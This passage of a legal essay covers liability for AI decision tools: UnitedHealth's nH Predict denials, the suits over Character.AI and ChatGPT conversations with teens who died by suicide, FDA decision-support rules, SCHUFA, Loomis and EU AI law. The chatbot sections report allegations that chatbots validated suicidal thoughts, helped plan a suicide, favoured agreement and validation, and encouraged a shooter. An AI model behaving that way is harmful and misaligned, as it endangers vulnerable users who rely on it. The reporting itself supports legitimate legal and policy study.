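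A reversal rate of this kind is the percentage of appeals that succeed, so it excludes denials that nobody appealed. The patients also allege that only about 0.2% of people appeal, though that figure comes from plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, not from Medicare Advantage. If the same rate applied to Medicare Advantage, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals. If reviewers reversed 18 of them, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would have checked the other 9,980 denials.

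Those unchecked denials could be wrong more or less often than the ones people appeal. Families with strong evidence and a helpful doctor are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But sick people also abandon good cases, as Martin may have done. A reversal also does not always mean that the original decision was wrong. Carolyn Williams, another of the patients, won an appeal on what her son calls a technicality. The patients allege that UnitedHealth usually gives way once an appeal reaches a judge. If so, reversals at that level are weak evidence that the tool made mistakes.

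The patients won about half of the first-level appeals whose results appear in the complaint, well below 90%. The sample is tiny, and their lawyers did not choose it to measure anything, but it shows that reviewers outside the company sometimes agreed that coverage should end.

Denial rates do not depend on who appeals, so they are better evidence that something changed. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Senate investigation that put UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims at 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. However, naviHealth began reviewing these claims for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and it brought its own staff and procedures as well as the tool. The rise does not show whether the staff, the procedures or the tool was responsible.

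### Why only the contract claims survived

In a February 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which claims could proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy, so the ruling contains no findings about how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. He wrote that UnitedHealth denied using the tool at all, a broader denial than the company makes now.

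Medicare normally requires patients to complete a four-level appeals process before they sue, and none of these patients had. Tunheim excused them for two reasons. Going without care during an appeal could cause harm that later payment would not repair. The process also looked futile, because UnitedHealth allegedly issued a new denial after each successful appeal and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process.

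Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. They were for unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and violations of state law in Oregon, Minnesota and California. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override "any State law or regulation" on the same subject, except state laws on licensing and solvency. They can override even state laws that are consistent with them. Federal rules already cover which services a plan must pay for and how it must decide whether care is medically necessary. To decide the bad-faith claim, for example, a court would have had to judge whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict to deny coverage.

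The two surviving claims rest on the insurance contract. One alleges that UnitedHealth broke the policy's terms, and the other that it broke the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten contractual duty to deal fairly. UnitedHealth stated in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". Tunheim reasoned that a court could compare the company's conduct with its own promise without imposing a state's view of how insurers should behave.

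The patients cannot argue in this case that letting software decide was unreasonable, only that UnitedHealth had promised something else. An insurer that removed that promise from its policies might avoid even the contract claim, though it would still have to follow the federal rules.

The distinction may also be hard to maintain, because showing whether UnitedHealth kept the promises in its policy requires evidence about how employees reached their decisions, and federal rules govern that process. UnitedHealth raised a similar objection when it asked Tunheim to reconsider. He refused in June 2025 but confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of the policy's terms.

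The promise might also be easier to keep than it appears, because UnitedHealth can argue that a physician made every decision if a physician signs every denial. The patients can better answer with the rest of the sentence, which says staff decide "based on the appropriateness of care". A physician who approved whatever the tool predicted would not be deciding on that basis.

Neither surviving claim is about whether UnitedHealth negligently caused Martin's death or Hull's stroke. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients' lawyers base their theory of damages on overpayment, arguing that members paid too much for insurance because the company unlawfully used nH Predict to deny claims. Members could win back part of what they paid without the court deciding who answers for the injuries.

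### The case in 2026

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who is handling the disputes over evidence, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's development and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth must also produce records on the appraisal, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These records should help to show whether the alleged 1% target existed. The company may withhold the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, which will make it harder for the patients to test whether the predictions were accurate, but the personnel records matter more for a claim about who made the decisions.

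Elkins left the central question, whether nH Predict determines coverage, for a later stage. On September 1 she let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from reconsidering prices that a regulator has approved. The defence could defeat the overpayment theory.

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set December 31, 2026, as the deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent others in a class action, and about December 6, 2027, as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients' experts until October 14 and told both sides to propose new deadlines. Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on September 18. As of December 2026, the court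 appears not to have certified a class or made a finding on what the tool decided.

### California's SB 1120 and the problem of rubber-stamping

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, puts a promise like UnitedHealth's into law. Health insurers may use AI when they review requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool must not rely solely on group data or "supplant" a provider's decision-making, and regulators may inspect it.

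A medical director who merely pushed a button, like the one in the Cigna case, would violate SB 1120 by not considering the patient's circumstances. A quick and deferential review would be much harder to challenge. The law sets no minimum review time, lets reviewers see the software's answer first, and does not require insurers to publish how often reviewers disagree with it. A physician could open the file, skim the treating doctor's recommendation and adopt the prediction, leaving much the same record as a careful review would. Automation bias could lead a physician to do this even without pressure from an employer.

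SB 1120 does not mention staff targets either. A regulator could argue that a target like the alleged 1% rule makes the software replace professional judgment, but would need internal records to prove the target existed. State regulators can penalise insurers that break the law, but it does not expressly give patients a right to sue. An insurer could argue that a tool used only to schedule reviews, as UnitedHealth describes nH Predict, does not itself deny or delay anything.

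SB 1120 would probably not have helped the patients in the Minnesota case, because federal law displaced their other state-law claims about how Medicare Advantage plans make decisions. Tunheim rejected the idea that state rules could survive by supplementing the federal ones, partly because the state laws before him added only a requirement to use "reasonable standards". That objection is weaker against SB 1120, which is more specific. But he also found the federal rules already fairly detailed and saw no basis for treating coverage decisions as a matter usually left to the states, and both points would count against SB 1120 too.

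Other states use different wording. A 2025 Texas law, SB 815, bars the companies that review claims from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". That could cover software that contributes to a denial a human signs, although a company could still say its software only informed the decision. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This addresses deference more directly than California's wording, but a medical director who glanced at the chart before agreeing with the software could still claim not to have relied on it "solely".

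## Lawsuits over chatbots that advised people at risk of suicide

No professional checks the answer when a person at home asks a chatbot for help, whereas UnitedHealth can point to a physician at the end of its review process. In two lawsuits, parents allege that conversations with chatbots led to their teenage sons' suicides. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026. *Raine v. OpenAI* began in a California court in August 2025 and appears to be still pending in December 2026.

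Character.AI is an app whose chatbots play characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also with one described as a licensed therapist. His parents saw him withdraw and took him to a human therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died in February 2024, moments after a character he had become attached to urged him to "come home". That reply was dangerous because of the months of conversation before it, which neither his parents nor his therapist had seen, even though it did not mention suicide.

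His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed his final messages but she had not been allowed to, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. The company she was suing, rather than a hospital, held the record of the conversations.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's *From homework help to suicide planning* (2025), a press release from his parents' lawyers, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and helped him plan his death. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* names three OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and relies mainly on product liability and negligence.

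Adam's parents blame the way OpenAI designed and released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. A law firm's summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, lists allegations that OpenAI rushed safety testing, gave inadequate warnings about psychological dependence, and used a memory feature and human-like cues that kept minors engaged. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* adds allegations that the design favoured agreement and validation, and that OpenAI's moderation systems flagged Adam's chats for self-harm but did not intervene.

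### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so she too took the plaintiff's allegations as true. The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. As AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* explains, they cited a long line of cases dismissing suits over speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide or a homicide. They also argued that users had a right to receive what the chatbots produced.

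Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters and social media posts without explaining what made the output expressive. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves content moderation to AI. Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the defendants could have raised the point again later in the case.

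The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, considers this plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech. He thinks the court could have asked who the speaker was. The defendants sought speech protection for the output by relying on the listener's rights, which let them avoid saying whether they had published the words themselves. That kept other defences open, for instance against defamation claims.

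Goldman is probably right that the output is speech in the ordinary sense, but the case could still proceed. Patients can sue doctors over careless advice, even though that advice also consists of words. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties apparently settled before any appeals court considered the ruling.

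### Whether the app is a product

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability could not apply. Conway followed a Florida case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a Lyft driver before a crash. The judge in that case had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design, not the information it displayed.

Garcia complained about both the app's design and its content. Conway let the product claims proceed only so far as they arose from alleged defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of reporting tools and its characters' human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of" these defects. The only claim she dismissed outright was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the ruling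 extended to chatbots the reasoning that courts had already applied to social media.

Goldman thinks design can't be separated from content, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point, since a missing age check matters only because of what a child may then read. He also argued that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so their absence cannot be a defect. That objection has been weaker since June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots, though, because a companion app is a different kind of service.

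A lawyer can describe a missing age check without quoting any of the chatbot's replies, but a complaint about ordinary medical advice is harder to separate from what the chatbot said. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Under Conway's approach, the parents might have to argue that the defect was letting the program produce such schedules at all. They also accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence, which addresses the content more directly.

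### Duty, Google and the settlement

Florida law usually makes people responsible for preventing another person's suicide only if they have custody or control of that person, as a hospital may. Conway rejected the argument that control over the app met this requirement. She found a duty under a more general rule, which applies to anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harm that they can control. On the facts alleged, releasing the app to the public met that test.

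The general Florida rule, unlike the *Scripps* ruling, does not depend on a relationship, so a company can owe a duty to a child unknown to its employees. The two courts applied different states' law, but the Florida rule suits chatbots better because a company releases one product to millions of people and can make it safer for all of them.

Conway also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly built the original model and supplied the computing services that Character.AI needed. If Garcia could prove this, Google might be liable as the maker of a defective component. It might also be liable for aiding Character.AI, because its own researchers had warned that users could read too much into such a model's words. Goldman worries that the defective-component theory could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for harm from other companies' apps.

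No court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Garcia had reached a settlement agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google by January 7, 2026, according to a filing from that day described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

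Nine months later, Character.AI entered bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Families who sue it now may have to compete with its other creditors for money. Whether they are paid could depend on whether a richer partner, such as Google, is also liable.

### OpenAI's terms of use and the misuse defence

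In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or getting around its safeguards. Users also agreed not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. OpenAI added that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

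HeartWise's licence left decisions to doctors, but OpenAI's terms leave them to the user, who in this case was a 16-year-old in distress. Terms of use are also hard to enforce against a child, because minors can generally cancel their contracts. Garcia cancelled any contract her son had made with Character.AI.

The terms might still matter as a warning. With no doctor to act as a learned intermediary, the notice to the user has to be sufficient by itself. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm does not warn a user or his parents that long conversations might make him worse, or that the safeguards might fail.

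Character.AI displayed a reminder above its chats that everything the characters said was made up, but Garcia alleged that many characters contradicted it by insisting they were real people. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read a warning, or who already knew the danger, loses a failure-to-warn claim. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the risks. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the user. An on-screen notice might never reach the parent who could act on it, so an effective warning may require a design change, such as requiring a parent to approve the account.

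Misuse is generally a defence to product liability only when the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to call conversations about suicide unforeseeable, because it trained ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations. That was four months after Adam died, so the post does not prove what OpenAI knew while he was using the product. The alleged moderation flags would be better evidence, though a court would have to decide whether a flag that no employee read counts as the company's knowledge.

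### Does the user's choice break the chain of causation?

The *Scripps* doctors and HeartWise could argue that a professional's judgment came between their advice and the patient, but in *Raine*, OpenAI can point only to the choice of the person who died. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for institutions that have custody of the person.

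One reason for this rule is that most people who have a similar conversation do not die, and nobody can be certain what one person would have done without it. Another is that fear of liability could make advisers turn desperate people away. The California Supreme Court raised that concern in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), when it held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. OpenAI could cite the case, but the Raines can reply that they accuse the company both of failing to refer their son to someone else and of making a product that encouraged him.

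The Raines also reply that the harm was foreseeable. If a design is careless because it might lead a vulnerable user to self-harm, the company should not be able to treat self-harm as an unrelated later event. This seems right for a product that allegedly deepened a teenager's despair and kept him talking. The traditional rule assumes that suicide is a choice independent of the defendant's conduct, which the Raines dispute.

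Even if the harm was foreseeable, Adam's parents still have to show that a safer design would probably have saved him. OpenAI's evidence about his earlier suicidal thoughts bears directly on that question. The 100 referrals help both sides, because they suggest that OpenAI's safeguards often worked as intended, but also that its system had many signs of danger while the conversations continued.

The foreseeability argument is weaker when the victim is someone other than the chatbot's user. A woman has sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

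A court may also give more weight to an adult's choice than to a 16-year-old's, and *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes related suits in which the people who died were as old as 48. Four of those suits, though not *Raine*, rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Under that law, a person's own choice does not always excuse whoever encouraged it. But the word "deliberately" is an obstacle, because a family would have to connect a program's words to somebody's intention.

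### California's new statutes and the coordinated cases

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still raise other defences, including that the system did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that the user was responsible.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users at risk to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives future plaintiffs a definite standard, though they must still show that the violation caused their injury. Adam died before either statute took effect, so how much the statutes can help his parents is uncertain.

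On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that the cases would pause until a trial judge took over. Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions, but the order did not rule on any of OpenAI's defences.

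In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed their own cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these cases to the states' earlier claims against Meta. A state that sues over unfair or deceptive practices may not have to prove why a particular person died, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. However, any penalties might not go to the families.

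## US and EU rules for software that only advises

The families in the chatbot cases could sue only after someone had died. Regulators can examine medical software before anyone uses it, but the US Congress has exempted many programs that advise doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such a program is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before it goes on sale. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and its wording is in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. In outline, the conditions are:

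1. The maker does not intend the program to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. The program displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
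4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Under the fourth condition, a program is a device if the doctor has no way of telling whether its recommendation is sound, even if a clause leaves the final decision to the doctor. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that makers explain in plain language whom the program is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the output alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data about the patient. The guidance is not binding, so makers may satisfy the condition in other ways.

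Two programs in the guidance produce similar kinds of output, but only one is exempt. The exempt program gives doctors a list of treatment options to choose from for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It uses the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record, and analyses no images or signals. It also names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and flags any expected information that is missing, so a doctor who doubts the list can check it against the guidelines. The program therefore meets all four conditions for exemption.

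The other program lists follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram. It uses the radiologist's written findings, not the image, and the decision is not urgent. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, but they don't adequately tell the doctor what information it takes from the record, whether they tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. The program is a device because the doctor can reject the list but can't review the reasons for it.

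The condition depends on what the maker intends, which the FDA judges from the design and labelling. So the kidney program stays exempt even if doctors at a busy hospital never open the explanation. The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation, but it must first find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, propose an order, and give the public at least 30 days to comment.

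Software that advises patients cannot use this exemption, because the third condition requires the user to be a health professional, though the FDA has other policies under which it leaves alone some low-risk products for patients. Insurers may not need the exemption, because the same subsection separately excludes administrative software, including programs that determine eligibility for health benefits or predict future use of care from past claims. An insurer could argue that a tool like nH Predict is administrative software, which would be excluded whether or not a doctor could review the reasons for its output.

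### Single answers and urgent decisions

The current guidance is more lenient than the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* of September 2022, which it replaced in January 2026. The main differences concern how much pressure a program may put on a doctor's judgment:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A reason for failing the third condition, and relevant to the fourth; more likely when a program gives a single answer | Relevant to the fourth condition; the statement about single answers is gone |
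| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth; some examples still cite the third as well |
| One specific recommendation | Fails the third condition, so the program is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise qualifies |
| Risk scores | Fail the third condition | Some receive the same leniency, such as a score for future heart disease |

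In 2022 the FDA reasoned that a doctor who sees only one answer is more likely to accept it without looking at other evidence, and it has not said that this was wrong. There is still a reasonable case for the change, since adding bad alternatives to a list protects nobody when only one treatment is suitable. But the National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation was the only appropriate option. Software makers will presumably make that judgment first, and they benefit from deciding that there was only one.

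Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe the change as lawyers who advise device companies. They welcome the leniency but wonder whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can be dangerous if nobody has properly validated them. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. Because the agency has only promised not to enforce its rules, and has not declared these programs exempt, it can start enforcing them without a new statute.

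The FDA still treats urgency as a reason to regulate. A program that reads patient records and warns of sepsis counts as a device, because a nurse or doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. The program in Mello's example, which failed to warn Mr. Park's nurse, would therefore need to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

The FDA would regulate some programs that predict death but not others. It would leave alone one that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, if the program draws on clinical characteristics and published evidence and a professional reviews the result. It would regulate one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate action. None of its examples involves withdrawing life support. The imaginary program that gave Gabriel Palmer a one-in-a-hundred chance of survival would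 be a device if it analysed continuous readings from his respirator. If it used only his diagnosis and his doctors' notes, and the hospital had a week to decide, its maker could argue that it resembled the transplant program. This distinction seems a weak safeguard for a child whose treatment might be ended because of the prediction.

Makers of software exempt from FDA review can still be sued, and the exemption may even leave them more exposed in one respect. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of device approval blocks many claims under state law. Exempt software never goes through that approval, so its makers can't use this defense. But patients who sue have no FDA review to consult for evidence of the software's weaknesses, and they can't argue, as Evans and Pasquale do for regulated software, that the FDA's oversight marks it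 as a medical product.

### SCHUFA and the score that settled a loan

European data protection law starts from the effect on the person. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the adviser was SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

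Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score on which a lender "draws strongly", even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so even if a bank employee was free to ignore the score, that rarely changed the result.

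The judges were worried about a gap in protection. Under SCHUFA's reading, it would not have to explain its method because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the method because it generally did not know it. OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to enforce it. Treating the score as a decision places the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information.

Such a score is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Article 22 is stricter about health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case. A European hospital whose doctors almost always followed a survival score might therefore have to justify the score as an automated decision, whatever its contract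 said about the doctors' authority.

The court took its finding about banks' behaviour from the German court and did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank that overrode one low score in five would be a harder case. The ruling also concerned data rights, so it does not settle when an adviser must pay damages for a death.

### State v. Loomis and the score that was one factor

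Seven years earlier, an American court had considered a score that a judge was free to reject. Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares offenders with others like them and rates their risk of committing more crimes. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge nevertheless mentioned the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

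In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider such a score if it is not "determinative". Loomis lost because the trial judge had given independent reasons for the sentence and later explained that it would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis could not see how the program weighed its factors, but this did not help his case because he had been able to check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that the score was wrong. The FDA's fourth condition is stricter, since the agency's guidance is that makers should explain their methods in plain language even when the software is proprietary.

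As a safeguard, the court required any report containing a COMPAS score to tell the judge that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies questioned whether it rated minority offenders too high, and that its makers or users must keep adjusting it as populations change. These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but no way to work out how far off it is for a particular defendant. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, thought a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal, whatever instructions the judge received.

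One case was about a loan and the other about a prison sentence, and neither decided who pays for an injury. They matter here because, as in a hospital, a company supplied a score and somebody else formally made the decision. Courts have issued few rulings in medical cases on how to classify that arrangement.

The two courts also used different evidence. The European judges relied on what banks usually did with low scores. The Wisconsin justices relied largely on one judge's explanation of one sentence, including a statement made after Loomis had challenged it. That explanation may well have been accurate, since the crime was serious and Loomis had a long record. But people can sincerely misjudge what influenced them, and almost any decision-maker can list other reasons afterwards. If listing other reasons is enough to make a score "not determinative", few scores will ever fail the test.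 Evidence of how scores are usually used, however, would not have shown what happened in Loomis's case, and he was entitled to a ruling on his own sentence.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a safety law adopted in 2024, is meant to make human checks effective before anyone is harmed. Article 14 requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,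 training and authority.

Article 14 does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, object that the article gives little detail about how to make oversight work. They imagine a clinic that buys a program which outperforms its doctors. The clinic limits the doctors to checking the program's output and, because checking is quicker than examining patients, gives each doctor more patients. Soon the doctors only have time to approve the program's recommendations. They could still reject any of them, and a court might blame them for not doing so, even though the clinic designed their work in a way that made rejection unlikely. Giorgetti and her co-authors borrow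 the term "liability sponge" for a person in this position, who absorbs blame that belongs partly to the maker or the hospital.

Automation bias seriously weakens any rule that requires a human to be present. Some experiments with clinicians suggest that knowing about the bias may not be enough to overcome it, and a warning in the manual could be used as evidence against the doctor. Still, a clinic like the imaginary one would have trouble showing that its doctors had real authority over the program. The Act at least gives a lawyer an argument against the clinic as well as the doctor.

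### The Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn AI directive

Compensation comes mainly through national negligence law and the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products, including software, that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The AI Act does not itself provide compensation.

The directive makes claims easier to prove. Besides the presumptions for technically complex cases, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Patients could use this last presumption once Article 14 applies to medical devices. If a family showed that a program gave doctors no practical way to question its output,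 the maker would have to prove that the program was not defective. The maker could dispute whether Article 14 was meant to prevent that kind of harm, and no court has yet ruled on the point.

Advice poses a special problem under the directive, much as it did in the American chatbot cases. The directive's recitals distinguish software, which is a product, from information, which is not. In 2021 the EU's court held under the previous directive that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed a harmful health tip. A program that calculates a wrong dose for a particular patient looks much more like faulty software than like a newspaper column, but a chatbot that repeats a false claim from a medical website is harder to classify.

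In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in October 2025. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. A patient suing a hospital for careless use of AI must rely on their country's ordinary rules.

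The loss is smaller for advisory software than it may seem, because a recital in the proposal said there was no need to cover harm that followed a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The drafters reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human act or omission, so causation would be no harder to prove than usual. That reasoning assumes that the human made a real assessment. In the imaginary clinic, doctors approve whatever appears on the screen, and the patient would still have been left to claim against the doctor as the liability sponge.

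### What three bioethics councils proposed

In May 2026, Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics issued a joint opinion that tried to address part of this gap. *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026) advises legislators and has no legal force. Its central proposal is that the hospital should be liable by default when a patient claims compensation. Depending on the country, this could mean strict liability or a presumption that the hospital was responsible, and it would cover cases in which the harm depended on how the AI system worked. The hospital could then recover money from the manufacturer, but from an individual doctor only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

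This lets the patient be paid without first working out whether the doctor, the software or the workflow was to blame. It also puts the cost on the organisation that chose the program and decided how much time doctors would have to check it. Hospitals would object that they cannot inspect a proprietary model any better than a doctor can, but they can refuse to buy it, or demand terms that make the developer pay for its mistakes, as Mello and Guha recommend.

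The councils also want to replace the "human in the loop" with "Human-in-the-Reasoning". They argue that if a highly accurate, certified program gave a diagnosis without an explanation, a doctor who disagreed and turned out to be wrong would be liable alone, with no chance of passing the cost to the manufacturer. Agreeing would be safer, even for a doctor with doubts. If the program explained its reasoning, the councils say, it would be fair to hold a doctor responsible for missing an error in it, just as with a colleague's opinion.

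The comparison with a colleague may rely too heavily on explanations. Giorgetti and her co-authors point out that explanations of an opaque model only approximate how it works and may mislead, and that doctors cannot always use them effectively. A plausible but wrong explanation could lead a doctor to make an error and then be blamed for it. The councils' rule on hospital liability would reduce the doctor's exposure to compensation claims, but not to criminal charges. They ask for more work on when uncritical reliance on AI should count as criminal negligence.

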